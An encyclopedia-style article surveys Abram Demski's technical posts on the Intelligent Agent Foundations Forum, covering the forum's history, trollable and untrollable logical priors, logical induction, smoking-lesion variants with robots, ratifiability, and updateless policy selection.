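# Abram Demski's posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

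## Demski, the forum and the questions it worked on

Abram Demski works on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and on logical uncertainty, uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner knows but that it has not yet computed or proved. In the years up to 2018 he published much of this work as technical posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). The forum belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on the safety of highly capable AI systems. The posts are working notes with proofs, proof sketches and the occasional retraction, and other researchers replied to them in the comments. The decision theory posts cover the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle about evidence and causes; policy selection, a way of deciding from a state of less knowledge; and logical counterfactuals,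 which concern what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

### The forum

MIRI opened the forum to the public on 18 March 2015, after a small group had posted privately for several months. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists early posts by Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Patrick LaVictoire. According to LaVictoire's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog LessWrong. MIRI wanted a place for mathematical collaboration that newcomers could still find and join. The scope was narrow. LaVictoire ruled out general machine learning, general philosophy of mind and even existential risk, unless a post applied them directly to MIRI's research problems. This partly explains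 why Demski's posts assume so much knowledge.

The forum lasted a little over three and a half years. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, gave the reasons for replacing it: the site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to enter, and it served only one of several approaches to AI alignment. The beta version of its successor dates from 10 July 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, and the full launch from 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, said that his team was working with MIRI to import all the old content and forward the old addresses. (He also gave the IAFF a life of two years, which does not fit the 2015 opening.)

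### Demski's route to MIRI

Demski was working on these questions before he joined MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, later the first author of the main paper on logical uncertainty, recounts this in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In December 2013, he described his proposal for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a mathematical theory to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski replied that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to one of his own. Garrabrant writes that Demski was right and had the better version.

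In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles. MIRIx groups were local and independently run, and met to work on MIRI's research problems. This one worked on logical uncertainty. Its members soon gave up on Garrabrant's proposal, but he and Demski still presented it that August, when they visited MIRI to talk with Soares, Fallenstein, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Garrabrant joined MIRI's staff before Demski. In October 2016 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said in MIRI's question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2016) that Demski had signed on as a research fellow and would work mainly on agent foundations. Demski seems to have started some months later, since MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists him as one of four new full-time researchers, along with Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen.

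Demski has since left MIRI, but he still works on topics from the forum. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in its profile *Abram Demski* as a research scientist at AFFINE who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He starts from the simpler case of an agent that must trust itself. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he describes the core question of this research as when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. Researchers say that a property "tiles" when it persists in this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance.

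### The Demski prior and the trollable mathematician

Standard probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit of π as an example. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give each possible value a probability of 10 per cent. But if the digit is 8, the claim that it is 7 is logically false, and the probability axioms require it to have a probability of about 0 from the start, because anything that follows from a tautology must be at least as probable as the tautology.

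Demski had proposed a way round this in 2012, which other researchers came to call the Demski prior. It starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence of the language a positive probability. The procedure draws sentences from μ one after another and discards any that contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is ever kept.

That gives a starting point, but a mathematician also learns. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* Demski wanted learning a proof to be an ordinary Bayesian update, so that the reasoner would respond to each new theorem in a way its earlier self would have endorsed. He left open whether the probabilities would settle down as the proofs accumulated. His next post on the subject, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, showed that they need not. (An imported copy carries the date 28 January 2018, but the post's list of incoming links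 includes a follow-up of 20 May 2016, so the original is at least that old. It therefore predates his appointment at MIRI.)

The theorem is easiest to follow in a variant that Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant. Let P be the reasoner's probabilities. Assume that a program can compute P, that P respects propositional logic, and that P assigns every theorem of arithmetic a nonzero probability. Let a be any sentence the reasoner is unsure about. An adversary, the "troll", wants to push P(a) down without lying.

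The troll first needs a theorem t that the reasoner considers no more likely than a coin flip if a is true, so that P(t | a) ≤ 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given a, then every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Checking whether P(s | a) > 1/2 would then separate every provable sentence s from every refutable one, and it is a known result of logic that no program that always halts can do this.

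The troll then shows the reasoner a proof of "a implies t". The proof is honest, since a theorem follows from anything. But the statement "a implies t" fails only where a is true and t is false. Conditioning on it leaves all the probability of not-a standing and removes at least half the probability of a:

P(a | a→t) / P(¬a | a→t) = P(a ∧ t) / P(¬a) ≤ ½ · P(a) / P(¬a)

The odds of a have at least halved. The updated probabilities still satisfy the assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again. A reasoner who began at 50 per cent is at 33 per cent or lower after one proof, 20 per cent or lower after two, and under 0.1 per cent after ten. The troll can then apply the same trick to not-a and push the probability of a back up towards 1. These swings can go on for ever if a is undecidable. Otherwise they can go on until somebody proves or refutes a, and the reasoner may be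 confidently wrong in the meantime.

Each step looks reasonable on its own. In Demski's example, someone may well come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. But nothing limits how far such steps add up. Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that, as his earlier proposal required, conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t itself. This changes the precise conditions a little, but the reasoner's probabilities still swing.

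Demski thought this problem mattered even if nobody is trying to deceive the reasoner, because the troll stands for any unlucky order of proofs, including the order in which the reasoner's own theorem prover happens to find them. Someone at MIRI suggested to him that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. A person who sees only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a stranger picked them at random or chose red ones. Similarly, a reasoner with a good model of the troll would expect the next unfavourable proof and hardly react to it. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, posted on 20 May 2016, Demski showed that this would not work for the kind of reasoner he had been studying. A troll can simply go through all the theorems of arithmetic and show that x implies each in turn. To keep the probability of x from falling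 to zero, the reasoner would have to give positive probability to x together with that whole infinite series of announcements. A program that sampled from the reasoner's beliefs would then have some chance of writing out a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. By June, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he was calling his choice of coherence condition "highly questionable".

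Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski wrote up on 23 January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat weakened the consistency check in the old Demski prior so that it rejects only contradictions that truth tables can reveal. This makes the probabilities computable to any desired accuracy. His new idea was to treat the random sequence of sentences as the sequence of statements that the reasoner will be shown. On seeing a proof of s, the reasoner conditions on "statement number n was s", which is stronger than conditioning on s alone. It expects statement n+1 to be a fresh draw from μ. Any undecided sentence S could be the next draw, so its probability is at least μ(S), and by the same reasoning it is at most 1 − μ(¬S). The troll can still present implications that count against S, but no number of them can push its probability below μ(S). The probabilities also converge, and the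 limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

So Bayesian updating on logic does not by itself make a reasoner trollable. It is less clear how much the new prior offers beyond that. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a hand-drawn version of the result, pointed out that μ has to sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a floor above any given level, and the troll can still move the probability of all the others across nearly the whole range. Convergence partly answers this objection, since the swings in any one sentence's probability must eventually die out, but until then a floor of one in a billion gives little protection. Another commenter found the solution "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner assumes a source with fixed habits and never learns what its source is really like. Demski still regarded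 logical induction, the market method described below, as the gold standard.

### Other posts on the forum

In the forum posts that can be dated, Demski's attention moves from logic towards decisions and values. The 2017 posts are dated by the newsletter that announced them.

- By May 2016: "All Mathematicians are Trollable"
- 20 May 2016: "You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It"
- 18 June 2016: "Questioning GLS-Coherence"
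- July 2017, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of MIRI's newsletter: "Futarchy Fix". Under futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets choose government policy, a bet on an unlikely disaster pays enormously to anyone who can cause it, and Demski changed the terms of the bets so that a would-be assassin and a would-be bodyguard earn the same return.
- September 2017, in MIRI's *Newsletters*: "Stable Pointers to Value", on how to give an agent the goal of serving what a person values when the agent could tamper with the very process that tells it what those values are.
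- December 2017, in Future of Life Institute's *MIRI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017): "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems"
- 23 January 2018: "An Untrollable Mathematician"

### Newcomb's problem, policies and markets

The decision theory posts assume familiarity with Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

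An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. If the agent takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. If it takes both, the box is full with probability 0.01, for an expected $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what an action causes, not what it indicates. The box is already full or empty, and the choice cannot change its contents. Whatever probability q the agent gives to its being full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

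Even EDT does badly if the large box is transparent as well, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave the small one behind. An agent that sees the million can infer nothing more from its own choice, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes for $1,001,000. The predictor foresees this, so such agents seldom see the million. An updateless agent picks a policy from an earlier, less informed position and then carries it out. The policy "leave the small box if the large one is full, otherwise take both" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, whereas always taking both is worth $11,000. Demski's requirement that a reasoner respond to proofs as its earlier self would have wished rests on a similar idea.

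All of this requires probabilities, and an agent that reasons about its own source code needs them for logical facts too. From late 2016 these probabilities usually came from a logical inductor, an algorithm that prices logical sentences like stocks. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day serves as the sentence's probability. A separate process publishes proved sentences over time. The traders are efficient programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor produces a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

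Garrabrant reached this in February 2016, on his walk to work. He had earlier given the Los Angeles group a problem he called the Benford test, which was to find an algorithm that gives the right probabilities to statements that look random to any fast program. An example is the statement that a particular number, far too large to compute, begins with the digit 1. About 30 per cent of such statements are true. He now saw that a trader could profit from any algorithm that failed the test. If the market priced shares in these statements at 10 cents, a trader could buy one every day and collect a dollar on nearly a third of them. A trader can also exploit incoherent prices. If a is priced at 40 cents and not-a at 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, suggested restricting the traders to strategies that vary continuously with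 the prices, and the same day she and Garrabrant showed that prices exist which no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues posted the paper on 12 September 2016. The trolling argument does not apply to these prices, because they do not come from conditioning one fixed prior on each new theorem.

An agent can use such a market to make decisions by checking the predicted reward for each action. But bets about an action the agent never takes never pay out. Suppose the agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and a rich trader bets that taking the $10 would lead to nothing. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5. The bet is then void, so the trader gets its money back and can place the same bet again. The usual remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some tiny probability ε, so that false bets sometimes lose. However,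 those bets are then settled by how an action turns out when the agent takes it at random. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem usually takes both boxes, and the predictor knows this but can't foresee the random exceptions. When the agent happens to take only one box, that box will be empty, and the agent will learn that one-boxing pays nothing.

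## The smoking lesion steelman: does an agent need causal reasoning?

CDT does worse than EDT in Newcomb's problem, and an updateless agent does better than either when both boxes are transparent. Demski suspected that an agent that chose its policy early enough, from a suitably ignorant position, might need only evidential reasoning in every supposed case for causal reasoning. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) he looked for a counterexample. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) Most researchers around MIRI assumed they should aim for updateless CDT. That requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody had, whereas updateless EDT needs only conditional probabilities.

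### The original problem

In the smoking lesion thought experiment, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Someone who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *smoking lesion* gives the usual verdicts that CDT smokes, because smoking has no effect on the cancer, and that a naive EDT abstains, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Abstaining looks foolish, because it means giving up a pleasure to get better news about something already fixed. The philosopher David Lewis criticized EDT as an "irrational policy of managing the news".

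In Newcomb's problem, defenders of EDT can reply that EDT agents end up richer. They cannot say this about the smoking lesion, so it became a popular argument for CDT.

EDT has a standard answer, the tickle defence. The lesion must work through something, such as a craving. A person who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and among people with the same craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers. An EDT agent therefore smokes too. Fallenstein had earlier given a version of this argument for AI, in which an AI system would know its own utility function and would behave correctly if it took that into account.

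Demski objected that the problem is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others. But if these people are EDT agents who abstain because of the statistics, those with the lesion abstain too, and the correlation between the lesion and smoking disappears.

### Robots that do not know what they want

To fix the problem, Demski needed agents whose own choices would produce the correlation. He imagined robots with two parts. An epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no information about which utility function the robot has. A decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to calculate the value of each action. The epistemic module has no access to this calculation, so there is no tickle to notice, and the robot can learn its utility function only from its actions.

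A factory has made two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all of this except which serial numbers are on the list.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
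| Smoke-lover, killed | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, not killed | +10 | 0 |
| Other robot, killed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, not killed | −1 | 0 |

The hunter kills every smoke-lover, but a smoke-lover still uses the row in which it survives, because its epistemic module allows for the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover.

Suppose the robots follow EDT with epsilon-exploration at rate ε. Robots that dislike smoking would smoke only at this rate. If smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would provide no evidence. A smoke-lover would put its chance of being killed at one half either way, so it would expect 10 − 50 = −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, and would start to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be on the list. A smoke-lover would then expect −90 from smoking and about 0 from abstaining, and would stop.

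The stable point lies in between. If smoke-lovers smoke with probability p, then the chance that a robot seen smoking is a smoke-lover is p / (p + ε). Abstaining remains worth about −50, because nearly all robots of both types abstain. Smoking is worth the same when

10 − 100 · p / (p + ε) = −50

which gives p / (p + ε) = 0.6, or p = 1.5ε. EDT smoke-lovers thus smoke only one and a half times as often as pure chance would make them. CDT leaves the chance of being killed at one half whatever the robot does, compares −40 with −50, and smokes. Since the hunter kills all smoke-lovers anyway, the CDT robot ends up with −90 and the EDT robot nearly always with −100.

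The result does not depend on equal numbers. A commenter worked it out for any share n of smoke-lovers and confirmed the answer with a short simulation. When n is below 90 per cent, smoke-lovers smoke at k times the exploration rate, with

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

which is 1.5 for n = 0.5 and 2.25 for n = 0.1. Above 90 per cent they smoke with probability p = 10 − 9/n. This is about 53 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of robots are smoke-lovers, and always when all of them are. When almost every robot is on the list, abstaining cannot bring much good news, and EDT has less reason to pass up the pleasure.

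Demski saw no way for updateless reasoning to help, because these robots have received no information that they could set aside. A smoke-lover's decision module uses the figure of +10 from the start, and adopting the policy "smoke" is as much a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is. One commenter replied that whether it helps depends on what a policy may contain. If a robot could hand control to a program that consults its true utility function, perhaps both types would turn themselves into CDT agents. But a robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, so it would worry that its successor might smoke. It would prefer to write the dislike into the successor by hand, and this choice would again reveal what it wants. The commenter accepted this objection.

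The weak point is the design of the robots, which Demski himself called bad. He thought it a fair extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a fair model of one way in which people don't know their own values, but he had no example with a better design. Another commenter proposed one. An agent may attempt a mission worth +100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it puts its chance of success at 50 per cent. It can first run a computation that lowers its payoff by 10 and changes this estimate to either 1 or 99 per cent. CDT runs the computation, for an expected payoff of 34.5. The commenter thought that EDT would tend to skip it, because agents who attempt the mission have usually just calculated a 99 per cent chance. However, an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it has not run the computation. The commenter came to agree that the example rested on a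 confusion, and kept it only to illustrate how badly one has to design an agent before CDT and EDT recommend different actions.

### Treutlein's reversed case

Johannes Treutlein, another commenter, used the same kind of ignorance in an argument against CDT. He kept the hunter and the two types of robot but changed the robots' preferences. These robots do not mind dying. Smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter kills, but −90 to one that survives, because it then falls ill and loses 100. Smoking is worth −100 to the other robots, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

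A smoke-lover ought to smoke, since the hunter will certainly get to it before the illness matters. A CDT smoke-lover, which puts the chance at one half, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other robots never have any reason to smoke, so that if it smokes it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It expects +10, smokes, and is right. (This takes for granted that smoke-lovers do smoke. With exploration there is a second stable pattern, in which every robot smokes only by accident. Smoking is then no evidence, and EDT also arrives at −40.)

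Treutlein blamed the way these agents calculate. A smoke-lover multiplies the probability that it is one of the other robots by the utility that a smoke-lover would get in that case. The probability comes from a part of the robot that doesn't know what it wants, and the utility from a part that does. If L stands for being a smoke-lover and N for being one of the others, each with its own utility function, a consistent calculation would be

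E[U | a] = P(L | a) · E[U_L | L, a] + P(N | a) · E[U_N | N, a]

Both types now calculate the same thing and act alike, so no robot can learn about itself from its action. In Demski's original case, each robot would value smoking at +4.5, the average of +10 and −1, and all of them would smoke, including those that dislike it. This removes the conflict between CDT and EDT, but the robots then ignore the one thing in them that carries information about their type.

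Another commenter defended CDT with a retelling of Treutlein's case. A kingdom contains good and evil people who don't know which they are. Wielding an enchanted sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to them, and gives an evil person a lifelong itch, worth −100. The payoffs are the same as for Treutlein's robots, except for one that the commenter thought Treutlein had got wrong. The commenter argued that someone who believes most people are evil should leave the sword alone, even if he happens to be good. He might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but that would be introspection, which the problem rules out.

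With these payoffs, a good person following CDT takes the sword only if more than 90 per cent of people are good, which is sensible given what he knows beforehand. But if only good people take the sword, taking it is excellent evidence of being good, and the retelling gives no reason to ignore that evidence. Demski thought Treutlein's example was excellent, and later wrote that this and other considerations had made him almost give up on CDT.

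He first tried to combine the strengths of the two theories. For a choice between two actions, he proposed to calculate the "gain" of each:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(not a))

The notation do(x) means considering the effects of bringing x about without treating x as evidence. The agent first updates its beliefs as if it had chosen a, then holds those beliefs fixed and calculates how much better a is than the alternative. It takes the action with the larger gain. In the original case, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so the smoke-lover smokes. In Treutlein's case, Demski calculated +10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, which again gives the right answer.

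But Treutlein showed that the 0 was a mistake. A smoke-lover that abstains still thinks it may not be a smoke-lover, in which case it would have lost 90 by smoking. The gain from abstaining is therefore 90 − 100 · P(L | abstain), which is above 10 whenever the probability is below 0.8. With half the robots smoke-lovers, the probability given abstaining can't exceed 0.5, so the gain is at least 40 and the robot wrongly abstains. Demski conceded the point. Treutlein also noted that the rule resembled the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory, and suspected it might lead to circular preferences.

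### Using the evidence of one's own choice

Demski's second post on the problem, dated 2 October 2017, started from the observation that CDT and EDT can differ only when something that causes the decision is hidden from the agent. If the agent has observed all the causes, it learns nothing more about them from its choice, and CDT has no misleading correlation to remove. So a case for CDT needs both hidden causes that an agent cannot avoid having and a reason to think that CDT treats them correctly.

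Hidden causes do exist, such as a cosmic ray that strikes a computer and changes its decision. But CDT is little help here and may do harm, because an agent that ignores what its actions indicate about their causes may not infer from its own strange behaviour that something has broken. Eisenstat had suggested the consistency of the agent's own logic as a better example. An action might be evidence about whether the logic is consistent, but it can hardly make the logic consistent.

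Demski now thought that CDT was also wrong on the second requirement, and he illustrated this with a forgetful football fan. The fan can never remember which team he supports, but he knows that when he buys something on impulse, it is nearly always his own team's. He would love a mug of his team and hate any other. If he follows EDT, he buys a mug, since one that he buys is probably the right one. If he follows CDT, he ignores this connection. With several teams to choose from, he then considers each mug more likely wrong than right, so he doesn't buy one. CDT avoids EDT's usual mistake of treating evidence as influence, but it does so by not using the evidence at all.

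His new rule keeps the evidence but does not let it pass for influence:

a* = argmax over a of E(U | a*, do(a))

The agent supposes that it has chosen a*, infers what this implies about itself, and then uses those conclusions to compare the causal effects of all its options. It keeps a* if a* is still the best option. Demski named this causal-evidential decision theory (CEDT).

The rule handles the original robots well. A smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke compares −90 with −100. If it supposes that it will abstain, and all other smoke-lovers smoke, it compares +10 with 0. It prefers smoking in both cases. The other robots always lose 1 by smoking, so they abstain. In Treutlein's case, both choices satisfy the rule. A smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke concludes that the hunter will kill it, compares +10 with 0, and prefers to smoke. If it supposes that it will abstain, it remains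 unsure of its type, and smoking looks too dangerous. The football fan has the same difficulty, because buying any of the mugs, or buying nothing, satisfies the rule once he supposes that he will do it.

An agent might pick the option with the highest expected utility among those that pass. Demski worried that this would bring back EDT's mistake, and in a third post he found a case where it does. Suppose Treutlein's smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. Smoking would confirm that the robot is a smoke-lover, for an expected utility of 10 − 1,000 = −990. Abstaining leaves an even chance that it isn't one, for an expected utility of −500. A smoke-lover would therefore abstain, though abstaining wouldn't stop it from being a smoke-lover. Demski proposed letting CDT choose among the options that pass, but it is unclear what the agent should believe when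 it chooses. If it starts from even odds of being a smoke-lover, CDT rates smoking at −40 in Treutlein's original case and goes back to abstaining, the answer Treutlein had complained about. Demski saw no good general solution.

### Ratifiability and the return of the tickle defence

In the third post Demski also recognised that CEDT was an old idea. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, required a choice to be "ratifiable", meaning that the agent would still prefer the choice after learning that it had made it. Jeffrey meant this condition to make EDT behave more like CDT, whereas Demski had arrived at it by trying to give CDT some of EDT's advantages.

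Sometimes no action is ratifiable. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who faces a good predictor and learns that he will show heads wishes he were showing tails, and vice versa. The usual remedy is to choose probabilities instead of a definite action, here 50 per cent each. Game theory guarantees that some such mixture is always stable. William Harper had defended this remedy in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory* (1986), arguing that nobody thinks worse of equilibria in zero-sum games because they sometimes require chance.

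Mixed strategies also change what an agent knows when it acts. Demski considered an EDT agent that explores at random and already knows its own policy, but not the outcome of the random draws. If a smoke-loving robot of this kind planned to abstain, it would already have drawn its conclusions from the plan. It would learn nothing more about its type if it then smoked by accident, so smoking would look better by 10, just as it does to CDT. The plan to abstain is therefore unstable, and the robot ends up smoking. This is a stronger version of the tickle defence, in which the agent's knowledge of its policy replaces the craving as the evidence about its type. By the end of October 2017, Demski had titled a post with the claim that mixed-strategy ratifiability implies that CDT equals EDT.

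But EDT then loses most of the behaviour people like it for. This EDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor cannot foresee its random draws. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, it betrays an exact copy of itself whose random draws are independent. The theories still differ when someone can predict even the random draws. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, EDT takes one box and CDT takes two.

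To close this gap, Demski proposed a "Law of Logical Causality", which says that an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that action. A perfect predictor's forecast counts as an effect of the choice, so CDT also takes one box. The hunter's list is not an effect, because a robot that knows its policy learns nothing about its action from the list. Demski considered the law rough and the whole structure "far from watertight". In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he later argued separately that the theories should agree, based on bets that a CDT agent would lose.

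### Later uses of the example

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, wrote that he had once regarded the smoking lesion as a fairly decisive objection to EDT, but that the tickle defence had made him less sure. He cited Demski's robots as a case in which the defence fails, because the agent cannot see one of the inputs to its own decision. Paul Christiano had argued that this doesn't count against EDT, since any decision procedure can go wrong when it lacks a critical fact. Carlsmith was not convinced, and thought that an agent ought to be able to avoid this mistake even if it is uncertain about its own psychology. But he also saw a drawback in Demski's later repair. A tickle defence strong enough to work every time would stop EDT from taking one box and cooperating with copies, which was largely why he was interested in it.

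Carlsmith also gave a new argument that the original problem is unstable. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that someone faces the problem repeatedly with nothing at stake. If he abstains a million times and the correlation holds, he will have been born without the lesion a million times. Either the stated base rate is wrong, or his choice in some sense controls the lesion, in which case abstaining is less foolish than it looked. Overall, Carlsmith still leaned slightly towards EDT over CDT. The objection that troubled him most was XOR blackmail, a puzzle about a predictor's letter where self-knowledge does not help.

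In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects to theorists who start from the answer that feels right in each puzzle and then look for a theory to fit, and he quotes Demski's post as an example. In his view, the intuition that one should smoke only points to a possible reason, such as the thought that deciding isn't about managing the news. That reason has to be judged on its merits, and it is hard to reconcile with the equally strong intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Demski's post does score CDT and EDT by the problems they get right, so the criticism is fair to parts of it. But Demski also gave a reason of the kind DiGiovanni asks for, suggesting that CDT ignores the correlations that would vanish if the agent could see all the causes of its decision. Treutlein's case counts against CDT partly because it shows what else is lost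 when the agent ignores those correlations.

Demski returned to the smoking lesion in 2026, in *coherent care*, asking which problems fairly test a decision theory. He treats a decision problem as a procedure that can be run with any method of deciding. A problem is "calibrated" for a method if the beliefs the problem supplies match the frequencies that result from using that method. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT, because CDT agents all smoke, with or without the lesion, so the correlation they have been told about does not hold for them. Demski had made the same complaint on behalf of EDT in 2017.

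His robots get the probabilities right, since beliefs and frequencies agree in equilibrium, but they seem to fail the test because Demski also requires calibrated utilities. All robots have the same information, and given that information, the value of smoking is the average of +10 and −1, but a smoke-lover's decision module uses +10. If we instead assume that the robot has observed its own utility function, its beliefs should reflect this. It would then know that it is a smoke-lover, and EDT would smoke.

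Lewis had rejected this kind of restriction in advance. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face such a problem, but thought decision theory should also cover partly rational agents. Demski replies that nobody deliberately designs a flawed agent, and that even an agent without introspection should learn from experience how it tends to behave. That is a good answer for someone building a robot, but less help to a person who already has such a blind spot and must decide today. In 2017 Demski had offered the robots partly as a model of such people.

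## Policy selection: deciding from a state of less knowledge

Updateless reasoning could not help the robots in the smoking lesion, because they had received no information to set aside. It does help in most of the other puzzles, and Demski also wanted it for agents that are uncertain about logic. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had described the obstacles to this in April 2017. An agent does not observe the results of actions it never takes, and a logical inductor cannot go back to not knowing something it has computed.

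### Garrabrant's two obstacles

In the 5 and 10 problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and a rich trader's void bets keep it from taking the $10. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor in which such a trader starts with most of the money and the agent keeps taking the $5 forever, which showed that meeting the definition of a logical inductor does not rule the problem out.

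Epsilon-exploration fixes this, but Garrabrant changed the payoffs to show how learning only from its random actions can lower an agent's score. The agent now gets one point for each dollar it takes, plus 100 times the probability its own market assigned to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would score nearly 105, while one that reliably takes the $10 scores little more than 10. But the market's probability is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent learns to take the $10, which earns five more points whatever that probability is.

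The example for the obstacle about computations uses a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent knows and a very powerful predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent gets up to 100 extra points, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which scores 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. But an agent that sees b = 0 gains nothing from taking the $5, and one that sees b = 1 can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. An agent that decides after seeing b therefore takes the $10 both times and scores 10. Garrabrant compared this to keeping secrets. A person with nothing to hide may still do well to act as if he had a secret, so that his silence gives nothing away when he does have one.

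A Bayesian agent could solve this by going back to its prior from before it learned b, but a logical inductor has no such prior. Researchers had hoped to get one from universal inductors, which are not told which mathematical theory they are dealing with, but *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not work. A short program produces the digits of π, whereas a sequence that follows π for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer description. A powerful universal inductor therefore predicts the digits of π well even if nobody has told it any arithmetic.

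### Averages and happy dances

The standard test for updateless reasoning is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs the agent $100. In the version with a logical coin, Omega replaces the toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some digit of π is even. An agent that has calculated the digit can see that the other outcome was never possible.

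Demski's first attempt at this, in May 2017, was *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. He assumed a solution to the problem of untaken actions, so the agent could work out what it would have earned with a different strategy. The agent faces a sequence of muggings on consecutive digits of π. In each round it compares the average earnings so far of a finite set of strategies, and it switches if another strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a small margin ε. Paying earns about $4,950 a round on average and refusing earns nothing, so the agent pays. Demski proved that its long-run average comes within ε of that of the best strategy in the set, provided that each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade.

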